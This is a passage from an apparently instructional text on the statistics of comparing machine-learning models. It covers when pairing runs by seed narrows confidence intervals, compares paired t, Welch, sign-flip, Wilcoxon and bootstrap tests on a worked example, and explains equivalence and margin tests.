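The appendix of Bouthillier and colleagues' paper mistakenly gives the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as σ_A + σ_B. Because variances add, the correct value is √(σ_A² + σ_B²). If σ_A and σ_B are both 0.5 points, that is 0.71 points instead of 1. Using the larger value as the baseline makes pairing seem to help even when the runs are unrelated. The significance test in the main text uses the correct formula.

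Pairing also has a price. The developer must estimate the noise from n differences, which gives n − 1 degrees of freedom (the amount of independent information behind the estimate). Two unpaired groups of n runs give 2(n − 1) when their variances are equal. Fewer degrees of freedom mean a larger multiplier t* in the confidence interval. If the estimated standard deviations match the true ones, pairing gives a shorter interval only when

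√(1 − ρ) × t*(n − 1) < t*(2n − 2)

which means that ρ must exceed 1 − [t*(2n − 2)/t*(n − 1)]². For 95% intervals:

| Runs per model | t* unpaired | t* paired | Extra width from pairing if ρ = 0 | ρ at which pairing starts to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.30 | 12.71 | 195% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 4.30 | 55% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 2.78 | 20% | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 2.26 | 8% | 0.14 |
| 20 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 3% | 0.06 |

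Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing runs when in doubt, since it "would not hurt" even if the shared source of randomness has little effect. Their claim is nearly true with 20 runs per model but wrong with three, a common number in published work.

### How strongly paired runs correlate

The best evidence for pairing by seed comes from a simulated economy. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained a simulated government to set taxes for 100 households, with and without the power to pay a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both versions. The correlation between the two versions' results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the government's objective and the outcome measured. In one comparison, basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 when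 Sharma paired the runs, and −0.097 to 0.018 when he treated them as independent.

Any positive correlation reduces the standard error of a paired comparison, but the paired interval also uses a larger multiplier, so Sharma's further claim that any positive correlation makes paired intervals narrower is not quite right. With his 22 pairs the multiplier makes little difference, and his correlations are far above the break-even value.

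Knopov and Shvai's correlations for neural networks are much less encouraging. The table compares the two sets of results and gives an approximate 95% interval for each correlation, computed by Fisher's method assuming the scores are roughly normally distributed.

| Comparison | Pairs | Correlation | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic simulator, lowest value (Sharma) | 22 | 0.68 | 0.36 to 0.86 |
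| Economic simulator, highest value (Sharma) | 22 | 0.99 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Small picture classifiers, two training algorithms (Knopov and Shvai) | 10 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.47 |
| Small picture classifiers, two activation functions (Knopov and Shvai) | 10 | −0.44 | −0.84 to 0.26 |
| BERT, two learning rates, sentiment task (Knopov and Shvai) | 25 | 0.48 | 0.10 to 0.74 |
| BERT, shorter and longer pre-training, sentiment task (Knopov and Shvai) | 5 | −0.43 | −0.95 to 0.73 |
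| BERT, shorter and longer pre-training, large inference task (Knopov and Shvai) | 5 | −0.51 | −0.96 to 0.68 |
| BERT, shorter and longer pre-training, small inference task (Knopov and Shvai) | 5 | 0.80 | −0.28 to 0.99 |

The negative values make a large positive correlation an unsafe assumption for neural networks, but they don't show that pairing does harm, because all four intervals include zero. The only clearly positive result outside the simulator is for two versions of BERT that differ in the fine-tuning learning rate. Each pair of runs started from the same pre-trained model, so the two runs shared the result of a long training stage as well as a seed number.

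In an earlier detection experiment, Knopov and Shvai compared the scores that models from two training methods gave to individual pictures. The correlation was 0.878 when the two models shared a seed and 0.876 when they did not. It was high because both models scored the same pictures, and sharing a seed added almost nothing. This is a correlation across pictures within a pair of models, so it cannot be used as ρ in the variance formula.

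Unlike the seeds in these experiments, the simulator's seed set the economy's initial conditions and later random events as well as the learning process, so both versions of the government faced the same economic luck. The versions also differed in only one policy tool. Sharma suggests that training settles into one of a few tax regimes, and that the seed largely determines which one, with or without basic income. His measurements support this for output, where the difference between two versions trained from the same seed was typically less than 15% of the difference between versions trained from different seeds.

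### Why the same seed can mean different luck

A training program draws numbers from the seed's random stream as it needs them. Suppose A has 10 million weights and B has 12 million. If both programs set the weights before shuffling the data, A's shuffle starts at number 10,000,001 and B's at number 12,000,001. The two models then see the data in unrelated orders, even though both runs use seed 42. The initial weights don't correspond either, since a number that sets a weight in A's third layer may set one in B's second.

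Giving both models identical starting weights doesn't guarantee that chance will affect them similarly either. Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent led to substantially different results. A new learning rate or training algorithm changes every weight from the first update onwards.

Dufour and colleagues tested whether starting weights that do well in one training run of a recipe also do well in others. They ran each of 10 sets of starting weights with 15 combinations of data order and training noise, then ranked the 10 sets under each combination. The average correlation between rankings was 0.36. The set with the best average came first in only five of the 15 rankings, and some sets were among the best three in one ranking and the worst three in another. If an advantage carries over this weakly when only the data order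 and noise change, the developer has little reason to expect it to carry over from A to a differently built B.

### What A and B can share instead

The data are the most promising thing to share. They were the largest source of variation in Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, and an unusually hard test split is likely to lower both scores. The medical model's figures give a rough idea of the possible benefit. If a split moved A and B by exactly the same amount, with a standard deviation of 0.012, and data order added independent noise of 0.005 to each, the correlation would be

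ρ = 0.012²/(0.012² + 0.005²) ≈ 0.85

That correlation would make pairing worthwhile with three pairs. The real correlation would be lower, because some splits suit one model better than the other. The figure of 0.012 also comes from only three splits. The calculation still shows why sharing a split is more likely to help than sharing a seed number.

If A and B use the same augmentation, they can also share data order and random edits, provided that these have their own random streams. Bouthillier and colleagues gave separate seeds to data order, augmentation and splits. Their version of PyTorch, the training library, had a single random stream for the models themselves, so they set its seed before creating the starting weights and again before dropout began. The second reset prevents a larger network's extra starting weights from shifting every later draw. A and B can also start from the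 same pre-trained model, but the result then doesn't show how they would compare with a different one.

Whether to pair also depends on the number of runs. With ten or more runs per model, pairing has little downside and is a reasonable default. With three to five runs and two different architectures, pairing makes sense only if the pairs share a data split or something else that should affect both models alike. Otherwise it is better to use different seeds and compare the two groups as independent. Knopov and Shvai calculated that, if the negative correlations were real, a new experiment on their small classifiers would need 36 and 28 runs in total with pairing, compared with 28 and 20 without it.

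The developer should make this choice before seeing any scores, and the analysis has to match it. Treating paired runs as independent makes the interval too narrow if their scores are negatively correlated, as Knopov and Shvai saw in their own comparisons. Computing both the paired and unpaired intervals and reporting the shorter one also understates the uncertainty, because its noise estimate is often too low by chance.

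## Testing whether a gain is reliable across paired runs

The developer trains A and B eight times each, in pairs. Both runs in a pair use one seed, which also picks the training examples, so the two models learn from the same sample. The developer scores every run on the same 200,000 test items and gets these accuracies, in percent:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
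| A | 91.0 | 91.6 | 90.7 | 91.9 | 91.3 | 90.9 | 91.5 | 91.1 | 91.25 |
| B | 91.1 | 92.0 | 91.2 | 92.1 | 91.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 91.55 |
| B − A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

B won every pair, by 0.30 points on average. The tests below check only whether the true average gain differs from zero. A different test is needed to tell whether the gain is large enough to justify choosing B, given the margin of 0.5.

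### The paired t-test

The paired t-test uses only the bottom row. The squared distances of the eight differences from their mean add up to 0.18. Dividing by 7 gives a variance of 0.0257, so the standard deviation is 0.160 points and the standard error is 0.160/√8 = 0.057. Then

t = 0.30/0.057 = 5.29

With seven degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.001. The multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.36, so the interval is 0.30 ± 0.13, or 0.17 to 0.43.

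This interval accounts only for run-to-run noise on one fixed test set. If the item variance is 0.05, as in the earlier example, sampling 200,000 items adds a standard error of 0.05 points, nearly as much as the runs do. The combined standard error is 0.076 points, which widens the interval to roughly 0.12 to 0.48 points. The gain is still clearly above zero, but the interval comes close to the margin.

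According to the statistics tutorial *Multiple testing* (2026), the test assumes that when the null hypothesis is true, the differences are independent, normally distributed, and equal in variance. Independence fails if the training samples overlap heavily, as they do in cross-validation, and Williams points to a version of the t-test that allows for the resulting correlation. To check normality, he suggests plotting the differences against the values expected from a normal distribution. With only eight differences, such a plot can reveal an extreme outlier but little else.

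With three pairs, the t-test depends heavily on a poor estimate of the noise. *Train, Test, Re-evaluate* (Bhardwaj, Vock and Steckhan, 2026) compared ways of training a detector that spots workers' hands near a saw, with three seeds each. One recipe gained 8.7 points over the baseline with a p-value of 0.071. In another comparison on a stricter metric, a gain of 1.7 points had a p-value of 0.012. The per-pair differences had a standard deviation of about 4.2 points in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Even when the differences are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from three pairs is less than a third of its true value about one time in ten. The t-test's large multiplier for three pairs, 4.30, allows for this, but only if the differences are normal.

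Bhardwaj and colleagues also report Cohen's d, on the grounds that it doesn't depend on the number of runs. But *t* is d times √n, and every comparison has three pairs, so d adds no information to the p-value. A result is significant exactly when d is above 2.48.

### Why Welch's test misses the gain

A developer who forgot that the runs were paired might use Welch's t-test, which compares two independent groups without assuming that their variances are equal. It divides the difference between the two means by a standard error computed from each group's own spread:

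t = (91.55 − 91.25)/√(0.160/8 + 0.194/8) = 0.30/0.210 = 1.43

Here 0.160 and 0.194 are the variances of A's and B's scores. The p-value is about 0.18, and the 95% interval runs from −0.15 to 0.75. There is now almost no evidence of a gain, though the earlier analysis of the same sixteen scores gave strong evidence of one.

The gap comes from the correlation between A's and B's scores, which is 0.93. Pair 4 was a lucky draw for both models and pair 6 an unlucky one. Welch's test counts that shared luck as noise, while subtracting within pairs removes it:

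0.1600 + 0.1943 − 0.3286 = 0.0257

The third term is twice the covariance. Pairing cuts the variance by a factor of nearly 14, so an unpaired comparison would need about 110 runs per model to reach the same standard error.

The paired result is the right one here because Welch's test assumes independent groups, and these are far from independent. But their correlation of 0.93 is high, closer to that of Sharma's economic simulator than to that of Knopov and Shvai's neural networks. It is plausible for A and B only because each pair shares its training data.

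### The sign-flip test

If A and B were equally good, a difference of +0.4 in some pair would be as likely as −0.4. The sign-flip test builds on this and needs no normal distribution:

1. Add up the differences, which gives 2.4.
2. List every way of putting a plus or a minus in front of the eight differences. There are 2⁸ = 256.
3. Compute the sum for each, and count how many are at least as far from zero as 2.4.

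Only two of the 256 sums are at least as far from zero as the observed 2.4. They are the observed sum itself and −2.4, which comes from flipping all eight signs. No other sum is further from zero than 2.2, the result of flipping pair 1 alone. The p-value is therefore 2/256, or 0.008.

Ronald Fisher introduced the test in 1935, using Charles Darwin's measurements of paired maize plants. All 15 of Darwin's pairs give 32,768 sums, which are slow to compute by hand but trivial for a computer. *Multiple testing* works through six of the pairs. The crossed plant is taller in five of them, but the self-fertilised plant is much taller in the sixth. As a result, 44 of the 64 sums are at least as extreme as the observed sum, so p is 0.69.

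The test still requires the pairs to be independent and the differences to be symmetric about zero if there is no true gain. The scores themselves can be badly skewed, as they are when runs sometimes collapse. If both recipes collapse equally often, a collapse is as likely to produce a large positive difference as a large negative one, so the test remains valid. The symmetry condition fails when one recipe collapses more often than the other.

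#### The smallest p-value the test can give

Reversing every sign in an assignment gives a sum equally far from zero, so at least two of the 2ⁿ assignments for *n* pairs always count toward the two-sided p-value. The p-value therefore can't be smaller than 2/2ⁿ. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) includes a short proof and uses eight pairs of data subsets to lower this limit to 0.008.

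The last column of the table gives p-values after the Holm correction, which limits false positives across several tests. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, here six.

| Pairs | Sign assignments | Smallest p-value | Smallest after correcting for six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 | 0.19 |
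| 7 | 128 | 0.016 | 0.094 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

With fewer than six pairs, no difference, however large, can be significant at the 5% level. With six, B has to win every pair to reach significance, because the second-smallest possible p-value is 4/64, or 0.0625.

In *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (2026), the proposed training method beat the best competing method on all five seeds for each of six kinds of network. Its average leads ranged from 2.3 to 13.4 points, but the p-value was exactly 0.0625 in all six comparisons because the test cannot give a lower value with five seeds. The paper acknowledges this limitation.

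A one-sided test, which looks only for evidence that B is better, halves the smallest possible p-value at five pairs to 0.031. The test is defensible if the developer would treat "B is worse" and "no difference" alike and chose it before seeing the scores. It doesn't help at three pairs, where the smallest possible p-value is still 0.125.

### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The Wilcoxon test also flips signs, but first replaces the sizes of the differences with ranks. In order of absolute size, the differences are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. Tied values share the average of the ranks they occupy, so the ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 3, 4.5, 4.5, 6, 7.5 and 7.5. The ranks of the positive differences add up to 36 and those of the negative ones to 0. Only 2 of the 256 sign assignments give a split this uneven, so p is again 0.008.

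Software can miss ties between paired differences. A computer stores 91.6 − 91.3 and 91.4 − 91.1 as numbers that differ around the fourteenth decimal place, so a program that doesn't round will rank them separately. This is harmless when every difference has the same sign, but it can change the p-value when the signs are mixed. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports a check for this in 24 comparisons of seven seed pairs each, which found one real tie and one near-tie that matched to 15 significant figures.

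The Wilcoxon test is often considered safe for small samples because it doesn't assume normality, but Williams notes that it does assume a symmetric distribution. It also has the same smallest possible p-value as the sign-flip test, so it can't reach significance at the 0.05 level with very small samples. *AgroVisNet* (2026) compared a plant-disease classifier with six existing models over five seeds. The classifier won every time, yet all six Wilcoxon p-values were 0.0625, or 0.375 after correction, while the paired t-test was significant. The paper explains why the Wilcoxon test failed, then treats the consistent wins, the confidence intervals and the t-test as converging evidence, but they converge because all three come from the same five differences per comparison.

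da Costa and Modenesi (2026), in *GraphNetz*, recommend Wilcoxon as the default for small samples, in software that compares neural networks for graph data. They ran both tests on 18 comparisons with ten seeds each. The tests agreed every time, and ten differences were significant. All ten had a corrected Wilcoxon p-value of 0.0117, the smallest possible, while the t-test's corrected values for the same ten ranged from 0.0005 down to less than 0.000001. The agreement is reassuring about the t-test at ten seeds. It is no argument for Wilcoxon at five, where da Costa and Modenesi themselves calculate that the corrected value cannot fall below 0.375.

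### The bootstrap of differences

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The developer draws eight differences at random from the eight in the table, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. They record the mean, repeat this about 10,000 times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the means. For A and B, that range is 0.20 to 0.40.

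That interval is about a quarter narrower than the t interval of 0.17 to 0.43, but it overstates the precision. Resampling treats the eight observed differences as though they were the only ones that could occur, so it doesn't account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from so few. The t-test accounts for this by using a larger multiplier.

A paired bootstrap interval can exclude zero too easily when there are few pairs. The mean of a resample always lies between the smallest and largest observed differences, so if every difference has the same sign, the interval must exclude zero, however small or few the differences are. If models A and B were equally good and the differences were symmetric around zero, three pairs would all favour the same model a quarter of the time. Declaring a difference whenever the interval excludes zero would therefore have a false-positive rate of at least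 25% with three pairs and at least 6% with five. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates the paired bootstrap with code on five pairs of scores in which one method wins every time, so its interval was bound to exclude zero.

Simulations also suggest that the bootstrap is unreliable for small samples. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, drew two groups of scores from known distributions thousands of times and counted false positives for six unpaired tests. The bootstrap produced far too many false positives unless each group had more than about 40 runs, and they advise against using it with fewer than 50. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compared t intervals with three kinds of bootstrap interval for average scores on medical images. With ten observations,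 the t interval contained the true value more often than any of the bootstrap intervals, but most of this advantage had disappeared by 25 observations.

Colas and colleagues also warn against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per group, but this advice looks mistaken. A permutation test is the unpaired version of the sign-flip test and shuffles which model each score belongs to. With three runs per group there are 20 ways to divide the scores, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/20, and an exact test can never reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. Yet in their table the test detects a small effect in 12% of simulations, probably because of how their code counts ties with the original grouping. When ties are counted correctly, the test is conservative in small samples.

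A bootstrap over only a few runs can still describe those runs fairly. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) uses four matched seeds per setting, computes all 4⁴ = 256 possible resamples, and prints the individual scores beside the intervals. It says that an interval excluding zero shows only that these four runs agree.

### When a run fails

The table shows the result each test would give if either A's run or B's run in pair 8 had collapsed and scored 10 points lower.

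| Pair 8 | Mean gain | Paired t, p | Sign-flip, p | Wilcoxon, p | Bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| A's run collapses | 1.55 | 0.26 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| B's run collapses | −0.95 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −3.5 to 0.4 |

In the middle row, B's average lead is five times as large, yet the t-test is no longer significant. One difference of 10.3 raises the mean to 1.55, but it also raises the standard deviation from 0.16 to 3.5. The sign-flip and Wilcoxon results don't change because B still wins all eight pairs.

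In the bottom row, B wins seven pairs but loses the eighth by more than its seven wins combined. The sign-flip p-value is therefore 1, because every other choice of signs gives a sum at least as far from zero. The Wilcoxon p-value is lower, at 0.20, because the Wilcoxon test uses only the ranks of the differences, so the loss counts only as the largest of eight. A developer who cares about the average should still prefer the sign-flip test, which gives the loss its full weight. If B really does collapse like this one time in eight, its average is worse than A's.

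In real training runs, a single run can account for most of the average gain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on arithmetic with random rewards, using 16 runs per condition. In one condition, accuracy rose from 13.5% by an average of 4.5 points. But the best run reached 80%, a rise of 66.5 points, so the other fifteen must have gained only about 0.4 points on average.

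A rare failure is more dangerous when it doesn't occur in the experiment. Suppose B usually beats A by 0.3 points but loses by 5.7 points in 5% of runs. Its true average gain is zero, but the chance that eight pairs include none of these losses is 0.95⁸, or 66%. In those experiments the scores look like the ones in the first table, and nearly every test on them is significant. All four methods share this weakness because none can account for a kind of outcome that is missing from the data. Colas and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when one model's scores were skewed. The ordinary t-test and Welch's test then had false-positive rates near 10% instead of 5%, even with large samples.

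How to treat a failed run depends on what would happen to it in practice. If the company would notice the collapse on validation data and train again, the developer should treat retraining as part of the method, apply it to A and B alike, and count the extra training toward the compute used. If a collapsed model could reach users, its score belongs in the average. The developer needs to set the rule before the runs, because dropping a bad run afterwards can easily create a false improvement.

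### A protocol that could not reject

In *When +1% Is Not Enough*, Du (2025) proposes a procedure for researchers who can do only a few runs. They train the old and new methods with the same three seeds, then compute a bootstrap interval for the per-pair differences, using the BCa method to adjust for bias and skew. They also run a sign-flip test. They claim a significant improvement only if the whole interval is above zero and the p-value is below 0.05.

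Du tested this on three datasets: CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes), CIFAR-10N (the same images with human labelling mistakes in the training set) and AG News (news stories in four categories). The changes were label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty, alone or combined with stronger image augmentation or random word deletion. In two control cases, the new method was identical to the old one. Gains are in percentage points.

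| Dataset and change | Gain in a single run | Mean gain over three pairs (95% interval) | Sign-flip p | Welch p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no change | 0.00 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing | 2.29 | 1.82 (0.37 to 2.62) | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing and augmentation | 0.32 | 0.93 (0.32 to 1.47) | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10N, smoothing | 1.88 | 1.02 (−1.26 to 2.25) | 0.50 | 0.39 |
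| CIFAR-10N, smoothing and augmentation | 0.66 | 0.93 (0.35 to 1.41) | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| AG News, no change | 0.00 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AG News, smoothing | 0.46 | 0.64 (0.46 to 0.79) | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| AG News, smoothing and word deletion | 0.76 | 1.03 (0.76 to 1.20) | 0.24 | 0.003 |

The protocol never declared an improvement significant, but with three pairs it could not have done so even if every gain had been 50 points, because the sign-flip p-value cannot be below 0.25. (The values of 0.24 arise because Du's program samples sign assignments at random instead of listing all eight.) Du presents the lack of significant results as a guardrail against over-claiming. Du acknowledges that the small number of possible p-values makes the test conservative, and expects it to detect moderate effects once researchers can run five or more seeds. However, the test still cannot reach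 significance with five seeds. It needs at least six, and with six the new method must do better in every pair.

The two control cases don't show that the protocol avoids false positives. Each compared a recipe with itself under the same three seeds, so the paired runs were the same computation done twice, and every difference was zero. Any test would pass this check, including Welch's, which also gave 1.00. To measure false positives, Du would have needed to give the two copies different seeds and repeat the comparison many times, as Reimers and Gurevych did when they split one network's runs into two pretend methods.

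The other six cases are no better evidence against Welch's test. Du calls the test optimistic because it found both AG News changes significant. But Du designed those changes to produce real gains of roughly 0.5 to 1 point, and the measured gains match, so the test may be right. The paired t-test would probably have detected the gains too. If each interval runs from the smallest to the largest of the three differences, as is usual with so few, the differences in the last row are 0.76, 1.13 and 1.20, and the paired p-value is about 0.02. The other AG News change gives about the same p-value.

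Du still has good reasons for being strict. Five of the six intervals lie entirely above zero, so a researcher relying on the bootstrap alone would have reported five improvements, using a criterion that gives a false positive at least a quarter of the time when there is no difference. The t-test controls that error only if the differences are close to normal, which nobody can check with three of them. Publishing a false gain also wastes the time of people who try to build on it. Colas and colleagues have similar worries and recommend a threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.05, which requires stronger evidence but still allows a large enough gain to pass.

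If a rule can never be satisfied, its result is known before the first run, and the six training runs add nothing to it. Readers may also mistake "not significant" for "no improvement". That can be wrong even when the test is able to reject the null hypothesis, as *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) shows. Its five-seed comparison found no significant difference between a new training method and its rivals in one test environment. A simulation then indicated that, if the rivals' worst-case scores were one and a half times as high, five seeds would detect the difference only a third of the time. With fifteen seeds, the difference from every rival was significant, with p-values below 0.002.

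With about eight pairs or more, a test can be strict and still reject the null hypothesis. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, used exact sign-flip tests on eight paired seeds for six main comparisons. A method that wins all eight pairs has a p-value of 0.047 after the Holm correction, just below the 0.05 threshold. With seven pairs, no result could be significant after the correction. For a single comparison such as B against A, eight pairs are enough even at the 0.01 threshold, since the smallest possible p-value is 2/256, or 0.008.

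A developer who can run only three pairs should report the three differences and the t interval, and decide on other grounds. For A and B, the paired t-test is a sensible main analysis, with the sign-flip test as a check that the result doesn't depend on normality. Both tests reject the null hypothesis, and either would have been reasonable to choose in advance.

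## Testing whether a gain is large enough to matter

B's average lead of 0.30 points over A is very unlikely to be luck. But at the prices in the example, B has to lead by 0.5 points to cover its extra running cost, and none of the tests above used that number. The developer can test the same eight differences against 0.5 with almost the same arithmetic.

### Three tests against a margin

The *t* statistic is the number of standard errors between the average gain and zero. Replacing zero with another number gives a test against that number. Let Δ be B's true average gain, d̄ the measured gain (0.30 points) and SE its standard error (0.057 points).

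A test of superiority by a margin can show that B's gain exceeds δ. Its null hypothesis is Δ ≤ δ, and the statistic is

t = (d̄ − δ)/SE

For B, the test statistic is (0.30 − 0.50)/0.057 = −3.5. The measured gain is below the margin, so the one-sided p-value is 0.995 and the test gives no evidence that B's gain is large enough to matter.

A non-inferiority test can show that a model is not worse by more than δ. Its null hypothesis is Δ ≤ −δ, and the statistic is *t* = (d̄ + δ)/SE. The test is useful when the candidate is cheaper. Suppose the developer also compresses B into a small model that costs $0.0002 less per request than A, which makes it worth adopting even if it is up to 0.2 points worse. Over eight pairs, the small model scores 0.05 points below A, with the same standard error as before. This gives *t* = (−0.05 + 0.20)/0.057 = 2.6 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.02, so the developer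 can adopt the small model even though it scored lower than A.

Both tests compare the gain with the break-even figure, which is +0.5 for B and −0.2 for the small model.

An equivalence test can show that the difference is smaller than δ in both directions. Its null hypothesis is that model B is either at least δ worse or at least δ better. The standard method, called TOST for "two one-sided tests", is to test each possibility separately at the 5% level and conclude that the models are equivalent only if both can be rejected. The method comes from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs it about as well as the original.

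For B and a margin of 0.5, the two statistics are (0.30 + 0.50)/0.057 = 14.1 and (0.30 − 0.50)/0.057 = −3.5, with p-values of about 0.000001 and 0.005. The TOST p-value is the larger one, 0.005, so B is equivalent to A within half a point. The two tests need no correction for multiple comparisons because the true gain can't be both below −0.5 and above 0.5. At most one of the null hypotheses is therefore true, and the chance of wrongly rejecting it is at most 5%.

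The developer can do both tests at once by checking whether the interval d̄ ± t* · SE lies between −δ and δ, where t* is the value that leaves 5% in one tail (1.89 with eight pairs). This works because the developer can reject Δ ≥ δ at the 5% level exactly when d̄ + t* · SE is below δ, and Δ ≤ −δ exactly when d̄ − t* · SE is above −δ. The interval leaves out 5% at each end, so it is a 90% interval, and the usual 95% interval is a little too strict for this purpose.

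| Conclusion | Null hypothesis to reject | Where the 90% interval must lie | B, with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better by more than δ | Δ ≤ δ | Above δ | No |
| Not worse by more than δ | Δ ≤ −δ | Above −δ | Yes |
| Equivalent within δ | Δ ≤ −δ or Δ ≥ δ | Between −δ and δ | Yes |

The 90% interval for B's gain is 0.30 ± 0.11, or 0.19 to 0.41. It lies above zero and within the ±0.5 margin, so the gain is reliable but too small to matter.

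The developer's decision depends only on the upper end of that interval. The developer doesn't need to rule out B being much worse than A, since that would be another reason to keep A. A full equivalence test suits the claim that either model could replace the other. Knopov and Shvai used one in their detection experiment because a gain beyond the margin would have justified adopting the newer training method, and a loss beyond the margin would have disqualified it as a replacement.

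### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

Welch's test, which ignored the pairing, gave a p-value of 0.18 on the same sixteen scores. Its 90% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.67, which includes both zero and gains well above what would justify the switch, so the result doesn't show that A and B perform on par.

With an ordinary test, collecting less data makes it easier to report no difference. An equivalence test instead requires evidence from whoever claims that the models are the same. In the detection experiment, with two runs per method, the 90% interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043, almost four times as wide as the ±0.01 window it had to fit inside to show equivalence.

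Knopov and Shvai also applied the test to eight comparisons using public collections of trained models. Two compare small image classifiers. The other six use BERT on three language tasks. In MNLI and RTE, the model judges whether one text follows from another, and in SST-2 it judges whether a film review is positive. Each difference is the first setting's accuracy minus the second's, in percentage points.

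| Comparison | Pairs | Difference | 90% interval | Differs from zero? | Within 1 point? | Within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture classifiers, two training algorithms | 10 | −0.02 | −0.80 to 0.77 | Not shown | Yes | Yes |
| Picture classifiers, two activation functions | 10 | 0.12 | −0.56 to 0.81 | Not shown | Yes | Yes |
| MNLI, lower or higher learning rate | 25 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.52 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
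| SST-2, lower or higher learning rate | 25 | 0.84 | 0.67 to 1.01 | Yes | Undecided | Yes |
| RTE, lower or higher learning rate | 25 | 9.83 | 7.37 to 12.29 | Yes | No | No |
| MNLI, shorter or longer pre-training | 5 | −0.94 | −1.14 to −0.73 | Yes | Undecided | Yes |
| SST-2, shorter or longer pre-training | 5 | −1.01 | −1.37 to −0.65 | Yes | Undecided | Yes |
| RTE, shorter or longer pre-training | 5 | 4.04 | −1.34 to 9.43 | Not shown | Undecided | Undecided |

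Three of the eight comparisons show no significant difference, for different reasons. The image classifiers are equivalent to within a point. On RTE, five pairs are too few to tell whether shorter pre-training is a point worse or nine points better.

The learning rates differ reliably on all three tasks, but the difference ranges from under half a point on MNLI to about ten points on RTE. A test against zero does not measure the size of the difference. Calculated from the intervals, *t* is about 5.7 on MNLI, 8.5 on SST-2 and 6.8 on RTE, so the evidence against zero is stronger for the 0.84-point gain on SST-2 than for the ten-point gain on RTE, where scores vary far more from run to run.

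Whether two settings count as equivalent depends on the margin. Pre-training for two million steps instead of one million gained about a point on MNLI and SST-2. With a margin of 2 points, the second million steps made no practical difference, but someone who plans to run the model a billion times might still want them. Testing one comparison at margins of both 1 and 2 points needs no correction for multiple testing, because any result that passes at 1 point also passes at 2. Knopov and Shvai recommend reporting the 90% interval beside the margin so that readers can apply their own.

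Rare collapses can make an equivalence test unreliable, just as they do the tests against zero. Suppose B usually beats A by 0.3 points but scores 20 points lower in 5% of runs. Its true average is then 0.7 points below A's, which is outside the margin. Eight pairs contain no collapse 66% of the time, and in most of those experiments the interval is well inside ±0.5. The developer would wrongly declare the models equivalent about 60% of the time, although the test is supposed to make that error at most 5% of the time. Knopov and Shvai advise checking the individual scores for failed runs before testing the average, and estimating the failure rate separately.

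### Adding the noise from the test items

The interval of 0.19 to 0.41 leaves out test-item noise. Suppose A and B disagree on 6% of all possible items, a slightly more cautious figure than the 5% in the earlier example. Then the test items contribute a standard error of about √(0.06/m), where m is the number of items. Combining this with the run noise gives:

| Test items | Standard error from items | Combined standard error | 90% interval for B's gain | Result at δ = 0.5 |
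|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.05 points | 0.08 points | 0.17 to 0.43 | Reliable and too small |
| 10,000 | 0.24 points | 0.25 points | −0.11 to 0.71 | Undecided |

On the smaller test set, we can conclude almost nothing from the same eight pairs of runs, because the interval contains both zero and gains that would justify the switch. More training runs would barely narrow the interval, since nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the test items.

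The same caution applies to the BERT comparisons. SST-2 has 872 test sentences, so a lead of 0.84 points is about seven sentences. The interval of 0.67 to 1.01 describes how the two learning rates compare on those sentences. If the two settings consistently disagreed on even 2% of sentences in general, an interval for new sentences would run from about 0.03 to 1.65. The settings would still be equivalent within 2 points, but they would miss equivalence within 1 point by a wide margin instead of narrowly. RTE has only 277 test items, but its ten-point gap is large enough to remain clear after allowing for new items.

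### The region of practical equivalence

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes what the analyst believed about the true gain before the experiment, and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. The analyst also sets a region of practical equivalence, usually ±δ, and adds up the posterior probability inside, above and below it. Under the decision rule Williams gives, if one of the three probabilities reaches a threshold such as 95%, the analyst concludes that the true gain lies in that range. Otherwise the comparison is undecided.

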